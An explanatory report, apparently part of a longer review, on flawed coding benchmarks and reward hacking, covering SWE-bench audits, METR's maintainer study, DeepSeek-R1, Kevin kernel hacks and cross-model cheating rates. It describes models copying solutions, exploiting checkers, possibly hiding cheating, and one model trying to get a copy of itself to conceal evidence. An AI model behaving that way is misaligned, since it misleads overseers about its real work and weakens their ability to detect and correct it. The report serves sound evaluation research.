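Not counting tasks with weak tests, 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of these could score at most about 77%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, remembered the original repair or copied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record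 past changes to the code.

### How faulty tests hide and imitate hacking

Weak tests let hacks pass, but overly strict tests can also hide hacking. If a test requires a detail that no one could infer from the task description, the models most likely to pass are those that have seen the answer. A higher score may then reflect memory or copying instead of skill.

OpenAI found such a case when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's researchers had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django, the software being patched, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The test result could not have revealed this because the patch was correct. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about the benchmark while an LLM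 judge rated how much they revealed. All the models questioned could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions.

Strict tests can also make honest work look like hacking. Suppose 1,000 programs pass the visible tests and 50 of them are hacks. The held-out tests reject all 50, but also 10% of the 950 honest programs. A researcher who counts every rejected program as a hack will report a hacking rate of 14.5% when the true rate is 5%. In EvilGenie, the held-out tests wrongly flagged honest programs that were merely slow.

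### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

OpenAI's engineers reviewed the tests, while METR (2026) had project maintainers review the patches in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Maintainers decide whether to merge pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and it did not tell the maintainers which were which.

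The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the highest rate a perfect author could expect and divided the models' rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of zero. If the maintainers sometimes accepted bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons.

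| Model | 50% time horizon by tests | 50% time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough estimates because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of durations and METR had to extrapolate. The choice of grader affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5 ranks second when graded by tests but ties for last when graded by maintainers, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

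Rejection by a maintainer is not evidence of hacking. Some rejected patches failed to fix the fault or broke other code in ways the tests had missed, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The models also had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after feedback.

Test scores and maintainers' acceptance both rose, whereas overoptimization would appear as test scores that keep rising while acceptance stalls. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstate how many patches a project would merge, but it gives little indication of whether the gap is growing.

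The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems. This need not contradict OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. OpenAI chose hard problems and checked whether the tests could reject a correct repair, while METR checked whether they had rejected one.

### A helpfulness score that rose as programming got worse

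These audits examined finished models. Developers can also watch a checker's score while training a model against a learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives one early account of this in a large model. DeepSeek says it used checkers to train the model in mathematics, coding and logic because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. General requests have no such checkers, so the company trained a reward model to score helpfulness.

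DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. These steps should have limited position and length bias. Even so, the helpfulness reward rose during the policy's training while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming contests fell.

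DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, and the checker did expose a harm that the reward did not show. But the two curves measure different abilities, general helpfulness and programming, whereas Gao and colleagues scored the same answers with both the proxy and the gold reward. Training on general requests might have weakened the policy's programming even if its answers to those requests had really improved. Human ratings of those answers or a control run without the helpfulness reward would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports neither for this result.

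As a remedy, DeepSeek used the helpfulness reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. The released model outperformed 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces.

Later accounts also describe models that exploited checkers. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to replace reference code in PyTorch, a standard software library, with GPU kernels, which are small programs that run a calculation quickly on a graphics processor. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference code instead of writing its own kernel. According to the paper, this typically happens when the tasks are too hard for the model, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Faulty tests that reject every honest solution should have the same effect, because then only hacks earn a reward.

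Switching to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters did not end the hacking. On some tasks, the model rewrote only simple operations and left the compute-heavy ones, which were worth speeding up, in PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

### Cheating rates without controls

More recently, two organizations have compared how often finished models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek were both at 75%, and Grok was at 78%. The security company Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, cheating rates in that test ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to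 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

Both comparisons place Claude Opus 5.5 far below the Grok and Gemini models, which makes that difference more credible. The percentages depend on the scenarios and the instructions. METR believes that prompts and the wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps.

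IT Brew links the cheating to RLVR. Small experiments make this plausible, but nobody outside the companies can train a second copy of a frontier model with a different reward to test it. The models in these comparisons differ in size, training data and safety training as well as in their rewards, so comparing their cheating rates can't show which of these caused the difference.

A low rate of detected cheating is also ambiguous, because the model may be cheating less or hiding it better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI disclosed included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR writes that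 ruling out such evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents for its evaluation of the model. In exchange, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR had deeper access when it later investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but the published version still omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
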